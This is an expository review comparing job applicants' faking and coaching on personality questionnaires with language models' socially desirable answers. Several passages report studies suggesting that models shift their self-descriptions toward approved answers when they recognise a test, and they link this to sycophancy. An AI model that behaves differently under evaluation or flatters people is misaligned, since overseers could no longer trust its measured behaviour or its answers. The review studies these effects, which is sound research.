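# Faking, Coaching and Item Exposure on Personality Tests: Job Applicants and Language Models Compared

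## How personality questionnaires are scored and why answers can be faked

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements about habits and feelings. The respondent marks how well each statement fits, and the marks add up to scores on traits such as conscientiousness. Employers use these scores in hiring because they give some indication of how a person will work. Applicants can fake their answers because the scores depend entirely on what they report, and wanting the job gives them a reason to do so. Röhner, Thoss and Uziel (2023) recount in *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring...* that psychologists have tried for more than 100 years to detect faked answers reliably, but none of their methods has won general acceptance.

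In the past few years researchers have begun giving the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to compare models with one another or to check how they are likely to behave. A model is not competing for a job, but its training text probably included many of the questionnaires and their scoring rules, which few applicants see beforehand. Its developers have also trained it to give answers that people like. How far personnel psychologists' knowledge of faking applies to models depends a good deal on how the tests work.

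### Scoring a scale by hand

Most questionnaires in this literature measure the Big Five, five broad traits that cover much of how people differ. Openness to experience means curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness means order and diligence, extraversion means sociability and energy, agreeableness means kindness and cooperation, and neuroticism means proneness to worry and upset. Some questionnaires score neuroticism in reverse, as emotional stability. Psychologists intended the five as neutral descriptions, but Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* that people prefer to score low on neuroticism and high on the other four.

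The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of statements, called items, for measuring these traits. Its sample questionnaire has 50 items, each rated on a five-point scale from 1 ("Very Inaccurate") to 5 ("Very Accurate"). In this rating-scale format, respondents judge each statement on its own. They first read an instruction to describe themselves "as you generally are now, not as you wish to be". The website lists the trait and scoring direction next to each item, so anyone can look up the scoring key.

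The Mini-IPIP6, a shorter questionnaire on the IPIP site, measures conscientiousness with only four items. Agreement raises the score on two of them (positively keyed) and lowers it on the other two (reverse-keyed). Under the IPIP scoring rule, an answer from 1 to 5 on a positively keyed item earns that many points. For a reverse-keyed item, the scorer subtracts the answer from 6, so a 5 earns one point and a 1 earns five. The scorer then adds the points, and dividing the total by the number of items puts it back on the 1-to-5 scale. The table applies the rule to three invented respondents and shows each answer followed by the points it earns.

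| Item | Keying | Candid respondent | Faker | Yes-sayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get chores done right away | + | 3 → 3 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| Like order | + | 4 → 4 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| Often forget to put things back in their proper place | − | 4 → 2 | 1 → 5 | 5 → 1 |
| Make a mess of things | − | 2 → 4 | 1 → 5 | 5 → 1 |
| **Average** | | **3.25** | **5.00** | **3.00** |

Someone who agrees with every item regardless of content, a habit psychologists call acquiescence, scores in the middle of the scale because the reverse-keyed items cancel the positively keyed ones. Someone who works out which end of the response scale sounds better for each item, and answers accordingly, gets a perfect score. Real fakers are usually less thorough. Röhner and colleagues report that the amount of faking differs from item to item and that some items are not faked at all.

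Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, put the difference between the two habits into a formula. They write an answer *x* as

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale (here 3), *θ* is the respondent's level on the trait, *k* is +1 for a positively keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, *b* is a general lean toward one end of the scale and *ε* is noise. The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, and the lean pushes them in the same direction. If *F* is the average raw answer to the positively keyed items and *R* the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones, the trait estimate is *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2 and the lean is (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*. For the yes-sayer *F* and *R* are both 5, which gives a trait level of 3 and a lean of 2. For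 the faker *F* is 5 and *R* is 1, so the trait level comes out as 5 and the lean as 0, exactly the numbers that an honest and extremely tidy person would produce. Reverse-keyed items therefore protect a score against acquiescence and do nothing against a respondent who pays attention to content.

### Faking good and the effect size *d*

Faking good means deliberately answering so as to look better than an honest answer would. The opposite, faking bad, occurs mostly in clinics and courts, where a person may gain from seeming ill, according to Martínez and Salgado (2021) in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*. Socially desirable responding is a broader term for any shift of answers toward what is generally approved of, including when people sincerely overrate themselves. A questionnaire records only the answers, so whether a respondent meant to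 mislead has to be inferred from the circumstances.

Scales differ in length and number of answer options, so researchers express distortion as an effect size, *d*. This is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their mean. If applicants average 4.0 on conscientiousness, other people average 3.6, and the standard deviation in both groups is 0.8, then *d* is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. With bell-shaped distributions, the average applicant would then score higher than about 69% of the other group.

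When the same respondents answer twice, a paired version of *d* divides the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. It can give a quite different number for the same data. If everyone in the example had answered under both conditions and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.8, the individual changes would have a standard deviation of about 0.51 and the paired *d* would be 0.79. This is higher than the unpaired *d* only because people's scores changed by similar amounts, which makes the divisor smaller. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) uses the paired version for models, so its figures are not directly comparable with unpaired human ones.

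The gap between a language model's score and the human average can look very different depending on which standard deviation it is divided by. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 44-item Big Five questionnaire 20 times. Its conscientiousness score averaged 4.69, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across the runs. The human comparison group averaged 3.55, with a standard deviation of 0.73 across people. The gap is 1.6 standard deviations if divided by the human spread and 7.1 if divided by the spread between runs, but the larger figure mainly reflects how consistent the model's answers are from run to run. The human standard deviation is the sensible divisor for judging how unusual the model's score would be in a person.

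### Three ways of studying faking

The most common design for studying faking is the instructed-faking study, in which the researcher tells some participants to answer honestly and others to make the best impression they can, or has the same participants do both. Because the researcher controls the instruction, there is little doubt that it caused the difference in scores. These studies show how far people can move their scores when they try, but they are a poor guide to how far applicants do move them. A student in a laboratory has nothing to gain and no reason to fear being caught, whereas an applicant may hold back out of honesty or caution. Martínez and Salgado pooled studies of forced-choice questionnaires, a format meant to resist faking, and found larger effects in experiments than in real selection. They concluded that faking may be partly a laboratory phenomenon.

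Comparing applicants with non-applicants, usually people already in the job or research volunteers, captures behavior under real stakes, but the two groups may differ for other reasons. People who apply for demanding jobs may really be more conscientious than volunteers, which would make faking look larger than it is. Employees have already passed a selection, so they may be more conscientious than applicants, which would hide some of the faking. A gap between group averages also can't show who is responsible for it. The same standardized gap (*d*) could come from everyone exaggerating slightly or from a minority lying heavily, and only the second would seriously distort the order in which an employer ranks the candidates.

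The most informative design tests the same people at high and at low stakes, for instance once as applicants and again in a study whose results the employer never sees. Researchers can then measure how much each person's scores shift and how much those shifts vary between people. Such data are hard to get. Often only the people who were hired can be retested, months may have passed, and familiarity with the questions can itself change scores. People may also flatter themselves when little is at stake, so the design measures only the extra distortion that higher stakes produce.

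### How a language model answers a questionnaire

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. To test one, a researcher writes a prompt with instructions, one or more items and a request for a number from 1 to 5. Software then draws the answer from the model's probabilities, so the same model may give a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. Sakai and colleagues presented their 44 items in sequence, repeated any question that did not yield a valid number and averaged the 20 runs. Meyer and colleagues presented each item in a new session, without the earlier items, and set the temperature to zero.

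Such details hardly matter for people, but they can matter a lot for models. According to the IPIP, order and number of answer options make little difference to people's results on its items. Salecha and colleagues found that models' self-descriptions became more flattering as the models received more items at once. They tested models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, but studies still need to report the number of items in a prompt.

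It is also less clear who counts as the respondent when the test-taker is a language model rather than a person. Sakai and colleagues used repeated runs of one model as respondents. Okada and colleagues had each of nine models answer as 50 invented characters with preset trait levels. This gave them known profiles to check the scores against, which no study of human faking has. Meyer and colleagues counted each of 56 models as one respondent and found that a general tendency to answer toward one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. This is a strong reason not to rank models by personality score. It is weaker evidence about socially desirable responding, because a shift shared by all models raises their average without adding to the differences between them.

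Two stages of training could each produce such a shift. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which includes questionnaires, scoring keys and research about them. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models which trait each item of four well-known questionnaires measures. The models averaged 0.94 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, where guessing among five traits would give 0.2. High scores alone don't prove that the models had seen the tests, since someone new to them could also guess what "Like order" measures. Given only a questionnaire's name and an item number, the average model produced wording no closer to the real item than a plain definition of the trait was, though GPT-5 did clearly better.

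After pretraining, developers train the model to follow instructions and, commonly, to produce replies that human raters prefer, which tend to be calm, friendly and helpful. If the model describes itself in the same voice, its answers will be agreeable and untroubled even though nobody trained it on a questionnaire. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models before and after this later training. The trained versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, with no significant change in conscientiousness or extraversion. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison and also found a shift toward desirable traits. Random answers average 3 on every trait, and the models in *The Personality Illusion* answered more erratically before the later training, so part of the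 gap could come from noise that held their earlier scores near the middle. But noise would not explain why the trained models moved in the desirable direction.

### What makes faking possible

Faking requires a reason to distort answers, some knowledge of which answers score well, and a format that allows those answers. Removing any one of these should reduce faking, at least in people, and most remedies psychologists have tried target one of them.

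Applicants and models differ most in why they give favorable answers. Martínez and Salgado treat the wish to reach some goal as a precondition of faking, and applicants plainly have such a wish. For a model, the nearest equivalents are a prompt instruction to make a good impression or earlier training that made approved answers more probable, and neither requires the model to want anything. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, point out that nobody can be sure whether a model's answers reflect self-examination, language processing without awareness, or chance. Okada and colleagues accordingly interpret questionnaire scores as tendencies to respond in certain ways under standard prompts, without making claims about inner dispositions. In this sense, comparing applicants with models means comparing their answers. "Faking good" is a suitable term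 for a model that was told to look good, if it refers only to the instruction and its effect. Without such an instruction, "socially desirable responding" is the safer description.

Applicants' and models' knowledge of the test is easier to compare. Most applicants can see that agreeing with "Make a mess of things" looks bad, and a coach or a leaked key can help with the subtler items. Models also seem to know a lot about these tests. In the tests by Salecha and colleagues, five randomly chosen items were enough for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and telling GPT-4 that it was taking one shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items together. When Han, Song and colleagues named a target score for each item, the best models missed it by 0.1 to 0.2 points on average, compared with about 1.7 for random answers on a five-point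 scale.

A rating scale does not limit how good a respondent can look. The faker in the table gave the best possible answer four times and could have done the same on all 50 items of the longer questionnaire, because a high mark on one statement does not prevent a high mark on the next. Forced-choice questionnaires limit this by making the respondent choose between statements that sound about equally good, so picking one means giving up another.

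## How much job applicants raise their scores, and how much models do

People told to fake a rating-scale questionnaire raise their scores by half a standard deviation or a little more. Real applicants seem to raise theirs by less, though the estimates vary widely. Most of these figures come from meta-analyses, which pool results from many earlier studies. According to Martínez and Salgado, a 1999 meta-analysis of instructed faking by Viswesvaran and Ones found an average *d* of 0.50 when one group answered honestly and another faked, and 0.70 when the same people did both. People who receive both instructions can tell what contrast the researcher is looking for, which may be why their scores moved further.

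### Applicants in real selection

Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006), in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, pooled 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored higher by 0.45 on conscientiousness and 0.44 on emotional stability, but only by 0.13 on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. These differences are smaller than those Viswesvaran and Ones found when people were told to fake. Other meta-analyses of applicants found larger differences. Martínez and Salgado put the average across traits at 0.30 for Birkeland and colleagues, 0.53 for Hooper and 0.70 for Salgado, so the highest estimate from real applicants is as large as the highest from laboratory studies.

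These studies all compare different people, with the drawbacks described earlier. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* makes the groups more alike by comparing 546 applicants who were later hired with 365 people already in the job. A statistical model separated faking, the tendency to pick desirable answers, from habits such as always choosing the ends or the middle of the scale. The hired applicants scored 1.00 standard deviation higher on faking and no differently on the habits. This is a difference in modeled faking, so it doesn't mean any trait score rose by a standard deviation.

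Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, pooled 20 studies in which the same people answered once as applicants and once at low stakes. People scored moderately higher as applicants, and their scores varied slightly less from person to person. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) gives their estimates of the increase as 0.59 for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion. The extraversion estimate is four times that of Birkeland and colleagues. One possible reason is that some non-applicants in the older studies were employees who had already passed a selection process.

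Hu and Connelly also found a larger gap when the application came first. Part of this could be regression to the mean. If an employer hires people partly for their high scores and researchers retest only those hired, the second scores will tend to be lower even if nobody faked, because some of the first scores were high by luck. The opposite order also has a weakness, because people who have just described themselves candidly may want to stay consistent.

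A recent Austrian study, *Testing personality in student selection* (Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer, 2025), used that opposite order. It followed 448 applicants for teacher training who answered a voluntary questionnaire while registering and the same items again in the admission exam. Average emotional stability rose from 3.48 to 3.97 on a five-point scale, while the other four traits rose by only 0.11 to 0.14 points. The published *d* of 0.92 for emotional stability is the paired kind, and dividing the rise by the spread between people gives about 0.77. Emotional stability also had the most room to rise. Conscientiousness, for example, already averaged 4.30 at low stakes.

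### Why instructions move scores further than a job does

In laboratory studies, everyone receives the same instruction to fake, and nearly everyone tries to follow it. Real applicants vary far more in how much they want to fake, depending on the person and the circumstances, as Schilling, Becker and colleagues (2021) point out in *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores in selection situations*. This alone could explain why scores rise less among applicants than in the laboratory. If everyone who fakes adds 0.7 standard deviations to their score, but only six applicants in ten fake, the average applicant gains 0.42, close to what Birkeland and colleagues found for conscientiousness.

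The two settings also differ in which trait scores people raise. Reviewing earlier work in *The "g" in Faking*, Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018) observe that participants in experiments raise all five traits by similar amounts, while applicants are subtler and more selective. Participants told to make the best possible impression aren't given an employer to impress, so they have less idea than applicants for a particular job of which traits matter. Conscientiousness and emotional stability look useful in almost any job, and applicants raise them most. Birkeland and colleagues found that the order of traits by score increase was substantially different for jobs such as sales, which suggests that applicants exaggerate the traits they think the job calls for.

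The evidence on individual applicants is less clear. Weissenbacher and colleagues asked applicants how important each trait was for a teacher, and those who rated a trait as more important did not inflate their scores on it more. Nearly all of them may have agreed that teachers need to be stable and reliable, in which case their ratings would have varied too little to predict inflation. The researchers also suggest that applicants may think it possible to seem too outgoing or too agreeable for university study.

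### Who fakes well

Working out what an employer wants is partly an intellectual task, so more intelligent applicants should be better at it. Few studies directly report how faking relates to intelligence, so Schilling and colleagues tested the link indirectly. They collected correlations between cognitive ability and personality scores from 66 studies with 46,265 participants. If more intelligent people fake more successfully, cognitive ability should correlate with favorable personality scores much more strongly in selection than in other settings.

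Schilling and colleagues found that ability correlated more strongly with personality scores in selection than outside it. For conscientiousness, the correlation was 0.13 in selection and 0.001 outside it. For emotional stability, it was 0.18 and 0.04, and the other three traits showed the same pattern. The correlations were higher in laboratory studies than among real applicants, at 0.25 and 0.08 for conscientiousness. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that differences in ability show more clearly when everyone is equally motivated.

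These effects are small. A correlation of 0.13 means that ability accounts for less than 2% of the variation in applicants' conscientiousness scores. Weissenbacher and colleagues also found that more intelligent applicants inflated conscientiousness and emotional stability somewhat more. But intelligence, age, gender, personality and motivation together explained at most 7% of the differences in faking on any trait, so most of what makes one applicant fake more than another is still unknown.

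Geiger and colleagues argue that such studies measure how much people fake but not how well. They took ideal profiles for three jobs (pilot, tour guide, and television or radio announcer) from O\*NET, an American database in which people rate how much their own job needs various qualities. They asked 210 volunteers to answer as if applying for each job. The pilot profile includes ratings, on a five-point scale, of 4.7 for self-control, 4.1 for persistence, 4.1 for concern for others and 3.5 for innovation, so an applicant who claimed the highest mark on everything wouldn't match it.

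Each attempt received two scores. *Elevation* is how far the average answer is above or below the average of the ideal profile. *Shape* is the correlation between the answers and the profile, so it shows whether the person knew which qualities matter more. For example, with one answer for each of the four pilot ratings, an applicant who marks 5 throughout averages 0.9 too high and has no shape score, because the answers never vary. An applicant who marks 4, 3, 3 and 2 averages 1.1 too low but has a perfect shape score of 1.

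Ability was unrelated to elevation but explained about 39% of the variation in shape. General knowledge mattered most, followed by skill at reading emotions in faces and then by reasoning. However, the shape measure was unreliable, and given the margin of error, the effect of general knowledge could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Matching the ideal profile also helps applicants only if the employer compares them with such a profile or distrusts people who claim to be perfect. An employer who simply adds up points, as in the scoring rule described earlier, would reward the applicant who marked 5 throughout.

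The two teams also disagree about motivation. Geiger and colleagues assume that all job applicants want to fake as much as possible, so differences between them come mainly from ability. The weaker correlations among real applicants in Schilling and colleagues' data are evidence against that assumption.

### What changes when a model sees more of the test

The best-known early study of this question in language models varied the number of items in each prompt instead of the stakes. Salecha and colleagues divided a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of 1 to 20 items and started a new session for each batch, so the model could not see its answers to earlier batches. They repeated each test 30 times. As the batches grew from 1 item to 20, GPT-4's scores rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points on the four traits where people like to score high, and its neuroticism score fell by 0.85 points. The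 average shift was 1.2 human standard deviations.

The table compares these shifts with two of the human results. Figures are in standard deviations between people, and positive numbers are moves in the approved direction. The middle column is recalculated from the published means and spreads.

| Trait | Applicants vs. non-applicants (Birkeland and colleagues) | Same applicants, high vs. low stakes (Weissenbacher and colleagues) | GPT-4, 20 items vs. 1 (Salecha and colleagues) |
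|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.45 | 0.29 | 1.42 |
| Emotional stability | 0.44 | 0.77 | 1.11 |
| Openness | 0.13 | 0.28 | 1.40 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.89 |

GPT-4's scores shifted more than the applicants' on every trait. The shifts were large on all of them, including agreeableness (1.20), so the pattern looks more like that of a laboratory participant told to make a good impression than that of someone applying for a particular job. This fits the prompt, which mentioned no job.

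As the number of items rose from 1 to 10, GPT-4's scores moved by 1.06 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. The other models shifted less: Claude 3 Opus by 0.62, GPT-3.5 by 0.48, Claude 3 Haiku by 0.29 and Llama 2 by 0.18. Salecha and colleagues concluded that larger and more recent models have a stronger bias. The increase from Llama 2 to Llama 3 fits this well, but Claude 3 Haiku does not, since it came out after GPT-4 and shifted less.

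Changing the order of the items had little effect on the shift in scores, as did raising or lowering the temperature setting. Paraphrased items produced similar shifts, so the effect does not depend on memorized wording. To check for acquiescence, the researchers wrote one version of the items in which agreeing always raised the trait score and another, using negations, in which agreeing always lowered it. The average shift was 0.76 points in the first and 0.37 in the second. Averaging the two cancels any growing tendency to agree and leaves a shift of about 0.57 points, or 0.85 standard deviations. Acquiescence therefore explains some of the shift but not most of it, provided that the model handled the negated items properly.

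A harder problem is that applicants and GPT-4 start from different places. Applicants answering at low stakes describe themselves, perhaps too kindly. GPT-4's answers to single items averaged 3.00 for extraversion, 3.25 for conscientiousness and 2.87 for neuroticism, all close to the middle of the scale. A model that answered at random or avoided committing itself would also score near the middle. The human average for conscientiousness that Sakai and colleagues used was 3.55, so GPT-4 began a little below a typical person and ended, at 4.20, well above one. This comparison is rough because the two questionnaires differ, but it suggests that a good part of the shift took GPT-4 from noncommittal answers to ordinary human ones. The 1.2 standard deviations therefore measure how much the answers depend on the prompt, and are a poor measure of how much the model exaggerates.

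### Health questionnaires and later models

O'Malley (2026) repeated the comparison outside personality testing in *Social Desirability Bias in Large Language Models Completing Health Screening Questionnaires*. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o1-mini) answered screening questionnaires for depression, anxiety, hazardous drinking and general lifestyle. Each model completed 100 trials with the items presented one at a time and 100 with the whole questionnaire visible. The models gave healthier answers throughout when they could see the whole questionnaire. Depression and anxiety scores fell by up to 11.9 points, with shifts of up to 1.3 human standard deviations.

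Here too, the starting score is oddly high. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire runs from 0 to 27 and the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire from 0 to 21, and doctors commonly treat 10 as the threshold for moderate symptoms on both. A score that falls by 11.9 points must have started at 11.9 or higher, so at least one model scored above that threshold when it answered the items separately. It is hard to read that score as a candid self-description. Answers spread evenly over the scale would give about 13.5 on the PHQ-9, which again suggests that the single-item answers carry little information.

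O'Malley's results also complicate the idea that the bias grows with capability. The smaller models shifted more on the mental health questionnaires, and the larger reasoning models shifted more on the lifestyle ones. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, the published version, reports that O'Malley collected the data in April 2025. All four models date from 2024, so the study doesn't show how the models of 2025 and 2026 behave.

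Evidence on newer models is more indirect. GPT-5's lead of 1.6 human standard deviations on conscientiousness, mentioned earlier, is more than applicants typically add. But Sakai and colleagues did not vary what the model knew about the test, so its high score can't be attributed to recognizing the test. Models can also lean toward socially approved answers outside personality questionnaires. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) used models as stand-ins for survey respondents on nine questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. On average, three models leaned further toward the socially approved answer than the human respondents had.

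### Why models give desirable answers

The stakes are the obvious explanation when an applicant scores higher in an exam than in an anonymous survey, because they are the main difference between the two. In the experiments by Salecha and colleagues and by O'Malley, nothing was at stake for the model in either condition. The closest equivalent to the applicant studies would keep the items fixed and vary only the stated consequences. Researchers could tell the model in one prompt that its answers will decide whether a company adopts it, and in another that nobody will read them. If the answers improved only under the first prompt, the comparison with applicants would be much stronger. Okada and colleagues instead told models to fake, so their experiment corresponds to the instructed-faking studies.

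The training on human preferences described earlier is a likely source of the overall lean toward desirable answers. Okada and colleagues connect this lean with sycophancy, the tendency of a trained assistant to echo its user's views. They suggest that a sycophantic model suits its answers to one person, while a model answering a questionnaire desirably does something similar for society at large. An experiment could separate the two by having the user express admiration for gloomy, solitary people. A model that mainly adapts to its user should then describe itself as gloomier, and one that follows general norms should not.

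The before-and-after comparisons in *The Personality Illusion* and *Personality Without Persons?*, described earlier, suggest that later training as a whole plays a role, but that training includes more than human preferences. A more decisive experiment would train several copies of one pretrained model, varying only which replies the raters reward. If rewarding blunt, moody replies produced blunt, moody questionnaire scores, preference training would be the cause. If every copy still described itself as calm and kind, the cause would have to be pretraining or the shared parts of later training.

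Salecha and colleagues favor another explanation, that models detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their answers. The effect of telling GPT-4 what it was taking, mentioned earlier, supports this. The models that shifted most, GPT-4 and Llama 3, were also among those that nearly always recognized the survey, whereas PaLM 2 recognized it 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. But recognition rates only loosely match the size of the shifts. Claude 3 recognized the survey about twice as often as GPT-3.5, yet one of the two Claude 3 models shifted more than GPT-3.5 and the other shifted less.

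Besides changing the chance of recognition, a longer prompt gives the model more of its own answers to predict from. When it answers 20 items in a row, each number it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so a few answers that suit a tidy, cheerful person make similar ones more likely. To separate this effect from recognition, researchers could ask a personality item alongside 19 other questions, which would be either personality items or unrelated questions, such as ones about geography. They could also supply earlier answers that suit an untidy, irritable person. The model's later answers should still become more desirable if recognition drives the shift, but less desirable if consistency with earlier answers does.

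The model may also be playing a likeable character. Training may have given it the role of a friendly assistant, and the many self-descriptions in its pretraining text may favor pleasant people. If so, it would give the same kind of answers whether or not it recognized a test, as long as the prompt evoked that character. Researchers could check this by telling the model to answer as a rude and disorganized person. If the likeable character explains the desirable answers, replacing it should remove the shift in answers between 1 item and 20. If the model has a general tendency to look good on tests, even the rude person's answers should become more flattering as the test becomes easier to recognize.

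Some evidence suggests that a likeable character is not the whole explanation. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that Ye and colleagues found that models avoid claiming less approved values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but reveal them in indirect prompts that describe a situation. A model playing one consistent character should give the same impression both ways. The result fits better with a bias that direct questions bring out, although the two kinds of prompt may measure somewhat different things.

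## What coaching and knowledge of the scoring key change

An applicant who wants to look good still has to know which answers earn points, and many guess wrong. Coaching is instruction on how to answer a test to score well, and it can come from a trainer, an advice book, a chatbot or a rumor among colleagues. Some experiments ask all participants to impress an employer but coach only half of them, so the difference in scores between the halves shows how much coaching adds to the effect of trying to impress.

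### Two paragraphs about scoring

The lightest coaching in this literature changed two paragraphs of the instructions. König, Jansen and Lüscher Mathieu (2017), in *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?*, offered a short course on personnel selection to 187 Swiss management assistants studying for a business diploma alongside their jobs. Everyone read an advertisement for an invented job with cues for all five traits, such as a wish for someone who "works in a conscientious way", and learned that "strongly agree" is the best answer for a desirable trait. One group of 93 then read that testers simply average the answers to all of a trait's items, after reversing the scores of reverse-keyed items. The other 94 read about integrity tests and the advantages and disadvantages of online testing.

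Both groups answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as if applying for the job, with a prize of 50 Swiss francs for the best 5%. Half an hour later they answered it again honestly. The researchers predicted each person's applicant score from the honest one and treated the difference between the actual and predicted applicant scores as faking. This adjustment keeps a tidy person who answered truthfully from looking like a faker.

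The informed group faked more on conscientiousness (*d* = 0.48), extraversion (0.31) and agreeableness (0.30), though the difference for agreeableness is significant only in a one-sided test. The differences for emotional stability and openness (both 0.15) are too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

On the five-point scale, informed applicants averaged 4.53 for conscientiousness and uninformed ones 4.33. The uninformed group was already within 0.67 points of the maximum, and two paragraphs of extra information closed about 30% of that distance. This is a large effect for so little text, but most of the faking happened without the information.

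Few people got a perfect score, even with the key. On conscientiousness, 13% of the informed group did, compared with 2% of the uninformed group. On extraversion, openness and agreeableness, nobody in either group did. But a perfect score is hard to get, because it requires the best possible answer on all 12 items for a trait. Someone with a 90% chance of giving the best answer on each item, independently of the others, would get a perfect score only 28% of the time.

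The averages are better evidence that people held back. Informed applicants averaged 3.96 on extraversion and 3.50 on openness, at least a point below the maximum on each. König and Jansen suggest that participants may not have seen which end of the scale was better for every item, or may have thought faking was wrong, and they note that Swiss applicants seem to fake relatively little. The advertisement may also have given too little guidance, because asking for someone "open for new challenges" doesn't make clear whether the company wants a vivid imagination.

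### What uninformed applicants believe

Applicants who don't know the scoring key often imagine a more complicated one. In interviews published by König, Merz and Trauffer in 2012, some applicants said they preferred the middle of the scale because extreme answers might make them look obstinate. Others avoided the middle because it might make them look mediocre. Some believed the test checks for consistency, so an applicant who had answered one item candidly would hesitate to fake a similar one. Some also admired psychologists' skill, which may have led them to expect sophisticated scoring.

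In *Applicants' Strategic Use of Extreme or Midpoint Responses When Faking Personality Tests*, König, Mura and Schmidt (2015) tested whether such beliefs affect answers. They gave 327 students one of two job advertisements, asking for either a "strong character" or a "well-balanced" one. The students then rated 40 statements chosen to be neither desirable nor undesirable, such as "I like to draw cartoons". Those who read about a strong character chose the ends of the scale for 10.8 statements on average, compared with 9.2 in the other group, and the midpoint for 10.0, compared with 11.0. The effects were small (*d* of about 0.2), but the advertisements differed by only a few words. The two groups' average answers did not differ significantly, so comparing only averages would have missed this kind of faking.

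The four conscientiousness items used earlier show how many points a respondent can lose through such beliefs. In the table, the candid respondent from that example applies for a job and wants to impress the employer. That wish is equally strong in the last three columns, which differ only in what the respondent believes about scoring. Each cell again shows the answer followed by the points it earns.

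| Item | Keying | Candid answers | Thinks the middle looks balanced | Thinks extremes look obstinate | Knows the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get chores done right away | + | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 5 → 5 |
| Like order | + | 4 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 5 → 5 |
| Often forget to put things back in their proper place | − | 4 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 5 |
| Make a mess of things | − | 2 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 5 |
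| **Average** | | **3.25** | **3.00** | **4.00** | **5.00** |

The applicant who chooses answers in the middle of the scale scores lower than they would by answering honestly. The one who only avoids the extremes gains 0.75 points, and the one who knows the key gains 1.75. An employer comparing the three might conclude that they differ in conscientiousness or in willingness to lie, when they differ only in what they believe about the test.

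Mistaken beliefs are a less certain explanation for the result of the two-paragraph experiment. König and Jansen did not ask participants what they believed, and they told both groups that "strongly agree" was the best answer, which should have weakened any preference for the midpoint. The extra paragraphs may have helped by ruling out hidden consistency checks or by mentioning reverse-coding. An applicant who follows the advice to agree strongly without noticing the reverse-keyed items scores 3.00, like the yes-sayer in the earlier example. In either case, the experiment probably understates how much the key would help an applicant who starts out knowing nothing.

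### More intensive coaching

Robie, Komar and Brown coached people by video in a 2010 experiment. König and Jansen cite it as a more intensive version of their own. All 192 participants answered in a setting that encouraged faking. Half received coaching, and half of each group had a time limit, which made no significant difference to scores. Coaching raised scores by an average of 0.76 standard deviations across the five traits. The table compares this with the effect of the two paragraphs.

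| Trait | Two paragraphs on scoring (König and Jansen) | Video coaching (Robie, Komar and Brown) |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Emotional stability | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Extraversion | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| **Average** | **0.28** | **0.76** |

Only the figures in the first column are adjusted for participants' honest scores, but this matters little because the unadjusted average for the two paragraphs is still only about 0.33. König and Jansen describe their effect as similar to those of more intensive interventions. That is true for conscientiousness, the trait they single out, but video coaching had two to six times as large an effect on the other traits. Almost every applicant can guess that employers like conscientious people, so coaching adds little there. It seems to help most with traits such as extraversion and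 openness, which real applicants raise least without coaching.

Coached participants looked much better on the traits but scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than uncoached participants on an impression management scale, which is meant to flag people who claim improbable virtues. Among uncoached participants, those with higher cognitive ability tended to score higher on this scale. Coached participants showed no such pattern, possibly because coaching gave them all the same strategy, while uncoached participants had to devise their own.

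Robie, Komar and Brown's simulation suggested that coaching would change who gets the job, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose an employer hires everyone whose conscientiousness score is in the top tenth of a large pool of uncoached applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. An applicant who gains 0.48 standard deviations from coaching can pass with an uncoached score only 0.80 above average, which about 21% of people reach. Coaching therefore roughly doubles the chance of being hired, mostly at the expense of uncoached applicants near the cutoff. If coaching raised everyone's score equally, the order of the candidates would stay the same.

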